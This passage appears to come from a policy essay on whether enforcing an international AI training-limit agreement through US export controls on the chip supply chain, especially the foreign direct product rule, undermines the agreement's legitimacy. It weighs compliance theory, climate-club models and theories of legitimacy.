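# Whether enforcing an AI agreement through US control of the chip supply chain undermines its legitimacy

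## Chip chokepoints, American export law and the meanings of legitimacy

An international agreement on dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) development would limit how states build the most capable systems, for example by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train one. No such agreement exists yet. Proposals for one often rely on chips for enforcement, because training a leading AI system takes many thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. A government that controls the supply can withhold the chips, or the machines that make them, from a state that breaks the rules or refuses to join. The United States has more of this control than any other country, through its own companies and through export regulations that it applies to companies abroad. American enforcement could hold such an agreement together, but it could also discredit it.

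In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how governments could check that others were keeping an agreement of this kind. They recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They also say export controls make verification easier, because fewer governments have to take part if fewer countries hold AI chips. They cover how to detect cheating but set aside how to respond to it, which is where the argument about American power starts.

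### Who makes AI chips, and with what

An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia, for instance, designs processors but owns no chip factory.

| Step | Main firms | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the processor | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) |
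| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Deposition, etching and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan for Tokyo Electron |
| Making the processor | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan; South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States for Micron |

In a chip factory, one machine lays a very thin film on a disc of silicon, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it with light. Another machine etches away the unwanted material, and inspection machines look for faults. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times on each disc, so a line missing any type of machine cannot run. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it.

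Customers still depend on the toolmakers after the sale. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, in the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron station staff full time in customers' factories to calibrate the machines and replace worn parts. The toolmakers also depend on parts from one another's countries. The lasers in ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines usually come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan.

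A step of this kind is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms or states control it that withholding it stops or limits production elsewhere. A country that hosts one is a chokepoint state, as the Netherlands is for lithography. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, but SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, still produces AI processors for Huawei by pushing DUV machines to their limit. About 40 per cent of the resulting chips are usable, compared with the usual 80, according to *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) in the Hindustan Times.

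The United States is also a chokepoint state, but an unusual one. American software, parts and machines go into nearly every other step in the table, including those in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and US export law makes use of this.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

Most export controls cover goods that leave the country that made the law. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) also requires an American licence for some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rule, which has separate versions for Russia, Iran, Chinese supercomputers and particular blacklisted companies. BIS added the version aimed at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in August 2020, according to its *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. In December 2024 it created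 the versions for chipmaking machines, with the stated aim of impairing the ability of certain countries and companies to make advanced chips.

The rule is in BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out what the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover.

#### Example: a Dutch machine and a Chinese factory

A Dutch company builds a deposition machine, which lays down thin films. Its engineers and assembly line are in the Netherlands. A factory in China that makes advanced chips wants to buy the machine. Before shipping it, the company has to answer these questions.

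1. Is the machine of a listed type? The chip-machine version of the FDPR covers specified categories, which include advanced deposition, etching and lithography equipment. This machine falls in one of them.

2. Does it have an American link? The company may have made it directly from listed American technology or software. The plant that built it, or a major component of that plant, may be the product of American technology. Or the machine may contain something that came out of such a plant, and a single integrated circuit is enough. A deposition machine has chips in its control electronics, and almost every chip factory in the world uses American tools. The circuit alone therefore brings in nearly any modern machine.

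3. Where is the machine going, and does the seller know? This version applies if the company has "knowledge" that the destination is Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the company cannot protect itself by not asking.

4. Does a licence requirement follow? A machine that meets all these conditions is "subject to the EAR". That phrase means only that BIS claims jurisdiction over it. Whether the company needs a licence depends on other parts of the regulations, and on their exceptions.

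5. Does an exception apply? For a Dutch exporter it does. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) excludes 33 countries from certain licence requirements for chipmaking machines, among them the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. BIS had left the list unchanged a year later. South Korea and Taiwan are not on it.

So the Dutch company in the example does not need an American licence under this version of the rule, though it needs a Dutch one if the machine is on the Dutch control list. If Washington removed the Netherlands from the exclusion list, the company would have to apply to BIS for the same sale, and BIS would probably refuse if the buyer were a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. A Dutch licence would not exempt the company, because under Part 734 a company that complies with foreign law must still comply with American law, and vice versa.

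US export rules can also cover foreign-made goods because of their American content. Such goods normally fall outside the rules if controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of their value, which is 25 per cent for most destinations. For listed chipmaking machines bound for China, BIS has set that share at zero if the machine contains an American-origin integrated circuit. Unless an exclusion applies, a single American chip therefore brings the machine under US rules, whatever its value.

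If the company ships without the licence it needs, it faces criminal and civil penalties under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the regulations. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a $20 million machine could bring a penalty of up to $40 million. BIS can also bar a company from trading in anything its rules cover. That may matter most to a foreign toolmaker, which can refuse to pay a fine from abroad but cannot easily build its next machine without American parts and software. ChinaTalk lists the threats as loss of American technology, fines and the seizure of assets.

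### What is in force in December 2026

The December 2024 controls on chipmaking machines still apply, with the exclusion for the 33 countries. The newest rule concerns the chips themselves. BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 19 November, and it took effect the same day, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It leaves the machine rules alone, judging by BIS's own summary, but it extends American licensing abroad in other ways:

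- A data centre anywhere in the world that rents out a significant volume of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China now comes under a licence requirement. The duty can fall on the foreign owner of the data centre as well as on whoever ships the chips.
- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for companies with American headquarters or an American parent.
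- Foreign chip factories and packaging companies face tighter conditions on whose chips they may ship. Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), point out that designers in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new terms. A factory in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence to deliver chips to an Israeli customer, unless BIS has separately approved that designer.

BIS also wrote in the rule that it intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it named possible consequences, including import restrictions and a downgrade of the country's status in the American export control system. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. The repeal also removed a version of the FDPR that covered the weights of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training.

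Two other measures are not in force. One would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. BIS issued it in September 2025, suspended it that November and later prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The other is the MATCH Act, a bill that would push allies to copy American controls on chipmaking machines and apply the FDPR to their companies if they did not. In early December, Congress had yet to vote on adding it to the annual defence bill.

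The suspended measure shows how quickly US export controls can change. ECRA lets BIS revise them without prior notice or public comment, so one office in Washington can impose or lift a worldwide restriction within days. Amending a treaty takes far longer and requires other governments to agree.

### Two designs for the same agreement

Suppose two versions of an AI agreement differ only in who controls exports of AI chips and the machines to make them. Both set the same limits on training and use the same inspectors, who report that a state has exceeded the limits. Under both, the penalty is to cut off that state's supply of the chips and machines.

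In the consent design, each chokepoint state has ratified the agreement and written the penalty into its own export law. The Dutch government stops ASML's shipments, the Japanese government stops Tokyo Electron's, and each company can challenge the decision in its home courts. Allied consent here means a chokepoint state's own decision, by ratification or national law, to apply the agreement's controls. Taiwan would probably have to use national law, because most governments do not recognise it as a state that can ratify treaties. The design's weakness is that if one chokepoint state refuses to ratify, or ratifies and then hesitates, its companies can keep supplying the violator.

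In the override design, the United States applies the FDPR to ASML, Tokyo Electron, TSMC and SK Hynix whether or not their governments have ratified the agreement, and those companies stop shipping because they fear American penalties. This extraterritorial enforcement, in which one state applies its law to the conduct of foreign companies outside its territory, closes the gap that a reluctant ally would leave. It also gives one government, itself a competitor in AI, the decision to punish and the decision to stop.

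The licensing system that the consent design needs already exists, though there is no AI agreement for it to enforce. In June 2023 the Dutch government announced licence requirements for exporting certain advanced chipmaking machines. Exporters apply to Dutch Customs, and sales within the European Union are exempt, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023). The current Dutch regulations list the machines by technology and performance, as shown in *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

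American practice mixes the two designs. The exclusion list in the example, for instance, leaves the licensing of Dutch machines to the Dutch. In its Russia controls, BIS exempts countries from certain American requirements once they have committed to substantially similar controls under their own laws. Under a narrower provision in Part 734, the zero threshold for American content does not apply to one class of lithography machine if the exporting country has put that machine on its own control list. An ally that consents keeps control of its own licensing, but it consents knowing what Washington can do if it refuses, and people disagree about how free such consent is.

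### Lawful, justified, accepted

The word "legitimate" invites confusion here, because people use it to answer three different questions.

One meaning of legitimacy is lawfulness, and whether the enforcement is lawful depends on which law applies. ECRA authorises BIS to regulate exports and re-exports of "items subject to U.S. jurisdiction", which leaves open how far that jurisdiction extends. American lawyers have doubts about the November rule in particular. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity, because no good changes hands. BIS had also lobbied for a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. The machine in the example raises fewer doubts under American law because it is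 a physical good that crosses a border.

An enforcement action that is lawful under American law can be unlawful, or at least contested, under Dutch or international law. A state ordinarily makes law for its own territory and nationals, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its jurisdiction on the technology. So it claims authority over a machine containing American technology even when a Dutch company builds it at home and sells it to a Chinese customer. Western European governments rejected a similar claim in 1982, when they told their companies to keep working on a Soviet gas pipeline in defiance of American orders.

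Whether the enforcement is justified is a separate question. Normative legitimacy means having a justified claim to be obeyed, which requires more than being useful. Someone could believe that the training ceiling is wise and that only the United States can enforce it, and still deny that the United States has any right to decide for a Dutch company. Someone else could answer that a danger to everyone justifies action by whoever is able to act. A court ruling would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether one state's authority over another's companies requires consent or can rest on good results.

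The remaining question, perceived legitimacy, is whether states and publics in fact believe an arrangement has a justified claim to be obeyed. Their views can differ, so the Japanese government might accept an American cut-off that the Brazilian public regards as bullying. People can also be mistaken, accepting an unjust arrangement because they are used to it or rejecting a fair one because they distrust its sponsor. Obedience is weak evidence of perceived legitimacy. If a toolmaker stops shipping to China because it fears losing its American suppliers, the penalty has worked, but the toolmaker's government may still regard the penalty as an outrage.

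A critic may object to the agreement, to the way the United States enforces it, or to the United States as enforcer. An agreement that dozens of states negotiated fairly might remain legitimate even if one of them enforced it high-handedly. But outsiders might see only the enforcement, such as a letter from the Commerce Department, and judge the whole agreement by it. Much of the dispute depends on how far resentment of the enforcement carries over to the agreement.

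### Joining and complying

A state joins an agreement when it consents to be bound, usually by ratification, and complies when it stays within the agreement's limits. Joining and complying often go together, but a party can cheat, and a non-party (a state that has not joined) can stay under the training ceiling for years simply because it cannot get enough chips to exceed it.

The override design widens the gap. If ASML withholds its machines under American orders and the Netherlands has not ratified the agreement, a Dutch company is complying with an agreement its own government has not joined. Judged by ratifications, the agreement would be failing there even though it had succeeded in keeping machines from the violator.

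American leverage over chips could increase compliance with an AI agreement while reducing participation. It could make enforcement credible, meaning that penalties are likely and heavy enough that a state expects to lose by breaking the rules, but it could also deter other governments from joining. It could instead bring states in, if membership were the surest way to keep buying chips. Much depends on assurance, a believable promise that a state which complies will not be punished anyway. A government that expects Washington to cut it off whatever it does has little reason to join or comply.

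### The dispute

Defenders of American enforcement hold that without it an agreement would rest on promises alone. They argue that the states controlling chokepoints in the chip supply chain might never all ratify, or might be unwilling to punish a large customer, and that a violator who knew this would not be deterred. Critics hold that if the United States enforces an agreement through its own law, on the companies of states that never agreed, the agreement will look like an instrument of American dominance, and China and much of the developing world will stay out. A third position would keep the American leverage but require several governments to agree before anyone lost access to chips.

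## The case that supply-chain leverage makes compliance credible

States keep most of the treaties they sign, though few carry serious penalties. Defenders of American enforcement expect an AI agreement to be much harder to keep, because it would require the leading states to give up something they badly want. If governments would keep it as readily as they keep other treaties, the United States would not need to threaten anyone's supply of chips.

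### Why a good compliance record proves little

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On compliance* that a state that breaks a treaty often hasn't decided that cheating is in its interest. The treaty may be ambiguous, the government may lack the means to carry it out, or economic conditions may have changed since it signed. They consider a treaty regime adequate if overall compliance is acceptable given the interests the treaty protects. Critics call their approach the managerial view because it treats a breach as a problem to manage. Its remedies are better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and transparency. Transparency can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from it.

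Chayes and Chayes also distrust punishment. They conclude that because only major powers can impose unilateral sanctions, "their legitimacy as a device for treaty enforcement is deeply suspect" (quoted in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*). Under a managerial AI agreement, a state that exceeded the training limit would face questions and consultations, and perhaps receive an offer of help for its regulator, before anyone restricted its chip supply.

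Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that we can infer anything from it about harder treaties, because governments choose which treaties to sign. They compare treaties to school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier music, so she can learn little from counting mistakes unless she knows how hard the pieces were.

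A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, cut the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Both sides could accept it because it largely matched what they already planned to build.

Downs and colleagues use a model of a tariff agreement to show why more demanding agreements need harsher punishment for cheating. Two countries each start with a 100 per cent tariff and agree to cut it. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a set number of periods. A 5 per cent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the agreement. Even if cheating ended cooperation for ever, no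 cut deeper than about 37 per cent would hold. The exact figures depend on the model's payoffs.

In this model, a punishment works if the violator loses at least as much as it gained from the violation. The punishment does not have to be proportionate or even-handed: "Fairness and justice must take a back seat to the correct disincentive." Critics of American enforcement reject putting deterrence ahead of fairness.

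Oil tankers provide a real case. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks on tankers. The tanks took up cargo space, so owners had good commercial reasons not to fit them, but almost all did. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. The tanks were also much easier to check than a discharge at sea, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. It does suggest that penalties and easy inspection work well together, and defenders of chip leverage would say that chips resemble the tanks because inspectors can count them and a supplier can refuse to deliver more.

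However, the START treaty cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that such cuts may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was gone. That may be right, but their measure of depth depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If governments came to fear advanced AI for their own reasons, a training limit would become a shallower commitment and need less enforcement.

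For now, a limit on training advanced AI systems would require major changes from the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, and little change from countries with no prospect of training such systems. The enforcement problem therefore concerns a handful of states.

### When would a state comply?

Suppose a government weighs only costs and benefits. It will comply if:

*chance of detection × chance that the penalty follows × loss from a chip cut-off > gain from cheating*

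The left-hand side is the loss the government should expect if it cheats. American leverage mainly affects how likely a penalty is to follow detection and how severe it would be.

#### Example: a state considering a secret training run

The numbers below are illustrative, and gains and losses are in arbitrary units. In every row, the state would gain 40 by cheating, and inspectors would detect a secret run 60 per cent of the time.

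| What the state expects | Chance the penalty follows | Loss from a cut-off | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington will stop all suppliers | 90% | 100 | 54 | Complies |
| Suppliers' governments may hesitate | 50% | 100 | 30 | Cheats |
| Washington will act, but the state has other sources of chips | 90% | 60 | 32 | Cheats |

The first and second rows differ only in how likely the state thinks the enforcers are to impose a cut-off, and that difference reverses its decision. With these numbers, the state complies only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the enforcers would penalise a detected violation. Better inspection can make up for some doubt. If the state puts that chance at 50 per cent, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80 per cent for it to comply.

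The threat of a cut-off deters cheating less if a state doubts that complying will protect it. Suppose the state in the first row believes there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington will cut it off even if it complies. Cheating then raises the risk of a cut-off from 20 to 54 per cent, which adds 34 to the state's expected loss. The gain from cheating is 40, so the state cheats. Even by the defenders' own calculation, then, leverage that looks arbitrary can fail to deter cheating.

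Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a fuller version of this reasoning to two rival countries that pause AI development. If one is caught cheating, the other restarts its own research rather than cutting off chips. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if the other catches it in time. Complying becomes the better choice once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent.

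At that threshold, which sounds easy to reach, a secret advance would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. This kind of deterrence makes cheating a bad bet, but it doesn't stop a government that is willing to gamble. A chip cut-off that comes after a dangerous system exists may be too late to matter.

Gan also asks whether a country would carry out its threat. In his example it would, because it would recover more by restarting than it would lose (1.2 against 0.8). A threat to cut off chips has to pass the same test. A cut-off deprives American and allied companies of sales, so a potential violator will ask whether Washington would rather deny the chips than sell them.

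An agreement's design can also reduce what a defector gains, and the less a defector gains, the lighter the penalty can be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on controls built into chips, compares possible agreements by how much the first defector's chance of winning the AI race would rise under each. It adds that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a defector would give up more of its own safety.

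### Penalties as a reason to join

Besides penalties for states that break the rules, defenders support penalties for states outside the agreement, which they think would lead those states to join. Their best model for this comes from climate policy.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) starts from the free-rider problem. Each country pays for its own emission cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so each prefers to let others do the work. The paper proposes a club whose members would keep their carbon price at or above an agreed level and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

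Nordhaus tested the design in a model of 15 countries and regions, with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 per cent. With no tariff, none joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought full participation. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to secure most of the possible gains. At $100, even 10 per cent did not bring everyone in. When he started the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and no penalties, the coalition fell apart in every run.

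He calculates whether the United States would gain by joining once the other high-income countries have joined, at a carbon price of $25. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4 per cent tariff.

Apply this to chips, and membership of the AI agreement becomes the condition for buying them. A state that would rather let others restrain their AI companies now has a reason to join, even if it never agreed that the limits were necessary. But the comparison with tariffs is weaker than it first looks:

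- Tariffs pay the countries that impose them. In the American example, the tariff improves the case for joining by $52.3 billion, and $36.7 billion of that is what the United States would gain by taxing outsiders. A chip ban brings in no revenue and costs the enforcers sales. Nordhaus himself warns that sanctions which hurt the sender are hard to sustain.
- He assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Members would first amend international trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, because squeezing the scheme into existing law would, he says, raise questions of legitimacy. An American order to foreign companies has no such amendment behind it.
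- Demanding clubs fail. At $100 a ton most countries in the model would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions, and with few members left, the tariff itself does less harm. A strict AI agreement might have the same trouble with the states that most want advanced AI.

Later work suggests that a climate club can be both large and demanding if the penalty for staying out is severe. Bourany (2024) models a club with a carbon tax of $110 a ton and finds that the best version includes every country except several fossil fuel producers, such as Russia and Saudi Arabia. It needs a 50 per cent tariff on non-members, far above the rates Nordhaus considered. Losing access to advanced chips might be as severe a penalty for some countries, but neither Nordhaus nor Bourany models chips.

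### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments require domestic companies to report large training runs and submit to safety tests. An International AI Agency would check that each country's regime met common safeguards. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country later found compliant could start buying again.

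The model is the nuclear regime, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks.

| | Nuclear energy | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets and checks safeguards | International Atomic Energy Agency | International AI Agency |
| Restricts exports to states without safeguards | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
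| Controlled goods | Nuclear material and processing equipment | State-of-the-art AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| Makers of each controlled item | 6 to 59 for dual-use goods | Often 1 to 3 companies |

Belfield does not expect governments to adopt this at once. He sets out four phases, which build on existing export controls.

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
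2. Every holder of a chip becomes responsible for it until the next holder takes over, and auditors check a random sample. If a chip goes missing, the last holder on record answers for it.
3. Participating states require security features in the chips themselves. These could verify a chip's location, or require a regular approval signal without which the chip slows down or stops.
4. States outside the International AI Agency lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

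Under the fourth phase, a government that wants to host a very large data centre but has no regulator for advanced AI could still buy phones, cars and ordinary servers. To import tens of thousands of AI processors, it would have to set up a regulator, accept the agency's safeguards and pass its checks. Chips go out of date within a few years, and a country that stops buying them soon falls behind. It would therefore have to keep passing the checks, and the threat of a cut-off would still give it a reason to comply after it had joined.

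The scheme needs few participants at the start, because all the crucial steps in the chip supply chain take place in the United States and four allied countries. It also would not affect most of the electronics trade. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

He lists several reasons for the producer states to take part. They share American worries about China and value their alliance with the United States. They would not want another country to train dangerous systems without oversight, or to become a "compute haven" that undercuts their own companies as a tax haven undercuts tax authorities. Once the regime existed, even a state that had disliked it at first would want to join to keep its access to chips.

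Belfield concedes three drawbacks. First, controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and research into training with less computing power. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was small and Chinese self-sufficiency at least years away, but a scheme meant to last would have to survive changes in both. Second, the agreement would create a hierarchy between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty make the same complaint, and he expects resentment from large chip buyers without effective regulators, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Third, the agreement would add to tension with China. He argues in response that it would let China regain access to chips if it could give verifiable assurances, which the export controls of the time did not.

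That answer is hard to reconcile with another of his expectations. He thinks the International AI Agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because Washington and its allies fear espionage. If membership is not really open to China, the promise of chips gives Beijing no reason to comply. The condition in the previous example, that obeying the rules must change what happens to the state, would not be met.

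In an earlier proposal that similarly ties trade to compliance, Trager et al. (2023) suggest an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI projects, against international oversight standards. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also restrict exports. In a stronger variant, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. This would avoid the problem of members who sign and then don't enforce, but each country would remain free to refuse.

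### Acting before allies ratify

Belfield's scheme depends on consent, and he notes that the existing chip controls rely on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement schemes may be decentralised and need not involve every signatory. The case for the override design goes further than either, because it does not require the allies' consent.

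Part of the argument is speed, since BIS can act without waiting for several governments to ratify a decision. Gan illustrates why delay might matter: computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster and leaves its rival less time to respond. In his main example, the agreement remains workable until about month 19 if the rival can respond at once, until about month 15 if the response takes one month, and until about month 11 if it takes two. He chose the inputs for illustration, and the response he models is restarting research, not cutting off chips. Unless the violator's existing chips contain controls of the kind in Belfield's third phase, it could keep using them, so even a quick decision to cut off supply would take time to have an effect.

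Allies could also remove much of the delay by agreeing in advance that a finding of violation triggers the penalty. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule, under which members authorise retaliation unless they all vote against it. American action would still be faster in the years before such an agreement took effect.

Second, a cut-off is less credible if any of several governments can veto it. Suppose it works only if three governments each apply it, and each is 80 per cent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all three act is about 51 per cent. In the earlier example, that would reduce the expected loss to about 31 and the state would cheat, even though no single government was especially unreliable. Governments influence one another, so the true chance would probably be higher. But a violator with a large market could concentrate its pressure on whichever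 government seemed most likely to give way.

The effect of one country's refusal to sell depends on the product. Only the Netherlands supplies EUV machines, so a Dutch refusal leaves a buyer with no alternative. If the Dutch do sell, other governments have no EUV machines of their own to withhold. For deposition and etching machines, Tokyo Electron competes with American suppliers. If Washington stopped the American companies from selling and Tokyo did nothing, the violator could order from Japan. The American companies would lose business without any benefit to the agreement, and they would have good reason to lobby for an end to the restrictions. Applying the FDPR to Tokyo Electron prevents this by restricting its sales as well.

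Defenders can also argue that using this leverage is legitimate. States that keep to a training limit give up commercial and military advantages on the understanding that others will too. If an ally that controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain lets its companies supply a violator, its decision harms the states that kept their word. On this view, the ally has a weak claim to object when the United States stops those companies, because it has no right to profit from undermining a protection that everyone needs. People who think authority requires consent will not accept this argument, but it gives the override a justification beyond American interests.

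American trade policy offers a partial precedent. Under the old rules of world trade, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to the trade body, without waiting for authorisation. Downs and colleagues cite scholars who believe this unilateral pressure inspired the stronger procedures that every member later accepted. Coercion may therefore sometimes lead to consent, but the countries under pressure already belonged to the trade system and wanted to stay in it, and the same can't be assumed of a new AI agreement.

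Relying on one government also weakens the override design's credibility, because that government can change its mind, as it did when it suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. A violator that expected to bargain its way out of a cut-off might put the chance of lasting enforcement well below 90 per cent. American export law offers no penalty against the United States itself, so if American companies exceeded the training limit, the other parties would need another way to enforce it.

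## The case that American coercion undermines the agreement's legitimacy

Critics of American enforcement can accept that a chip cut-off would hurt, and even that it would deter. They object that an agreement meant to last for decades cannot rest on fear of the US Commerce Department. Their argument has five steps:

1. Rules bind states because the states have accepted them.
2. If the United States enforces the agreement through its own law, against companies whose governments have not ratified it, that acceptance is missing.
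3. The United States does not face the penalty that it imposes on others.
4. Other states therefore see the agreement as a tool of American dominance.
5. Some of them stay out, and some of those that join comply only while someone is watching.

The argument moves from a claim about what makes a rule binding to a prediction about how governments will behave. Either could be true without the other, since Washington could wrong a government that still joins and complies, and it could provoke a boycott by doing something entirely justified.

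### What makes a rule binding

Governments obey most international rules, although very little forces them to. Franck, in *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), found this more interesting than why citizens usually obey national laws, which police and courts enforce. Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, a calculation that obeying is in one's interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed.

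Suppose a Japanese official refuses a licence for an etching machine because the buyer's country has broken the training limit. The official may fear American penalties on Japanese companies, may judge that Japan is safer if the limit holds, or may think that Japan has a duty to obey the agreement. The machine stays in Japan in all three cases, but the motive affects whether Japan will keep complying. An official who fears penalties will reconsider once American attention moves elsewhere, and one who is thinking of Japan's safety will reconsider if the limit no longer serves it. An official who accepts the agreement's authority needs a special reason to break it, because the ministry has come to see keeping it as part of Japan's interest.

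Hurd uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, which can come from a rule's content, its source or the procedure that produced it. A state may therefore sign a rule it sees as illegitimate, or see one as legitimate without signing it, so the first step in the critics' argument is plausible only if "accepted" means more than "ratified".

Franck (1995), in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, comes closer to the critics. He argues that states comply voluntarily with a rule when they believe that its makers and enforcers followed "right process". Among states, that process has traditionally started from sovereign equality and the principle that only a state's own consent can limit its sovereignty. But Franck points out that the duty to keep agreements cannot itself come from an agreement, since a state would need a prior duty to keep that one. He concludes that states must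 have some obligations they never chose, which come from membership of the community of states. Counting restraint on dangerous AI among these obligations, as a defender of American enforcement might, would be a stretch because no state has yet adopted the training limit being enforced.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule and reject the critics' premise that it depends on the consent of states. They argue that consent is neither sufficient nor necessary. It is not sufficient because a government that abuses its own people has no authority to pass on. A weak democracy's consent doesn't establish legitimacy either, because joining is "hardly voluntary" if staying out is very costly, as with the World Trade Organization. Consent is unnecessary because requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a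 veto over valuable institutions.

They propose three tests instead:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals.

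Buchanan and Keohane's view weakens the critics' case about China, because China's refusal would not by itself count against the agreement. It weakens the case about allies much less. Buchanan and Keohane keep a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are all democracies. The presumption can be overcome, since they say that a democracy waging an unjust war could not discredit an institution created to stop such wars merely by opposing it. An ally that knowingly armed a violator might be in a similar position, but an ally whose parliament was still debating the treaty would not.

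They also think that powerful states usually threaten weak states less when they act inside institutions than when they act outside them. So dropping the requirement of universal consent does not entitle Washington to act alone. The critics can still make a weaker version of their first claim, that a rule needs a suitable institution behind it and that the consent of democracies is normally part of what makes an institution suitable.

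### What enforcement without consent removes

The second step, that American enforcement removes acceptance, is too sweeping. If sixty states had ratified the agreement and asked Washington to enforce it, an American order to ASML would override only the Dutch government, and the other parties would still accept the agreement.

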